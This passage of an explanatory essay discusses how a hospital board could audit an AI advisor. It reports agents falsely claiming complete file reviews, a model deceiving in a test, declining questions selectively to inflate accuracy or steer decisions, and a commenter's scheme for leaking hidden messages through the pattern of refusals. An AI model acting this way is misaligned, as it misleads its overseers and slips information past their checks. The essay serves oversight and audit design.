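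An audit needs reliable answers to check against, and getting one for the treatment might require another trial. A cheaper method is to plant questions with known answers. Smyth and colleagues hid defects in the files and found that agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The hospital could similarly ask about old treatments under invented names. This would catch an advisor that misleads selectively only if it couldn't tell the planted questions from real ones and if they seemed important enough to mislead the board about.

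There is little direct evidence on whether current models deceive only when the stakes are high. When Casey and colleagues told the informed model that the death room was permanently fatal, only Claude Opus 5's rate of deception changed much, falling from 100 to 76 per cent. This variation increased the harm to the victims but not the benefit to the model, so it provides little evidence about whether an advisor would wait to deceive until it had more to gain.

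### Refusals as messages

An advisor that may decline to answer can also be selective about which questions it answers. If it would get 80 of 100 questions right and can tell which 20 it would get wrong, it can decline those 20 and score 100 per cent on the rest. This is honest and useful if the advisor doesn't know the 20 answers, but it could get the same score by declining 20 questions whose answers it knows and would prefer not to give. The board should therefore check what share of questions the advisor answered and which ones it declined, as well as its accuracy.

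Refusals also distort published comparisons. In Smyth and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused all three tasks that involved reviewing code for risks, probably because of safety training. Its results therefore cover only the other two tasks, and it left at least one file unopened in each of those 40 runs. The test doesn't show how it would have reported the reviews it refused.

The board can learn something about the answer from a refusal. Suppose half of all treatments work, and an advisor that wants the board to adopt them says "yes" when it knows a treatment works and otherwise declines to answer. If the advisor knows the truth about 80 per cent of treatments, a treatment it declines to discuss has an 83 per cent chance of being bad. If it knows the truth about only 20 per cent, the chance is 56 per cent, close to the 50 per cent for a treatment picked at random. As with silence, the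 board needs to know how often the advisor has the information to interpret a refusal.

Current models also answer when they should decline, so an answer is weak evidence that the advisor had the information it needed. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Yang and colleagues found that when a request left out necessary facts, models assumed them without saying so and went ahead 41.1 per cent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them, on average, 24 per cent worse at abstaining.

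Refusals can carry a hidden message. A commenter on Fischer's post pointed out that an oracle can send up to one bit per question by choosing whether to answer, even if every answer it gives is safe. About 8,000 questions would carry a kilobyte, which the commenter thought might be enough to do serious damage. Fischer agreed, and thought the risk would be worse if the oracle lured people into asking more questions or relaxing the safety filter. A hospital can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what it will do after a refusal, such as keeping its current treatment and asking its pharmacologist, so that the advisor can't use refusals to get easier questions.
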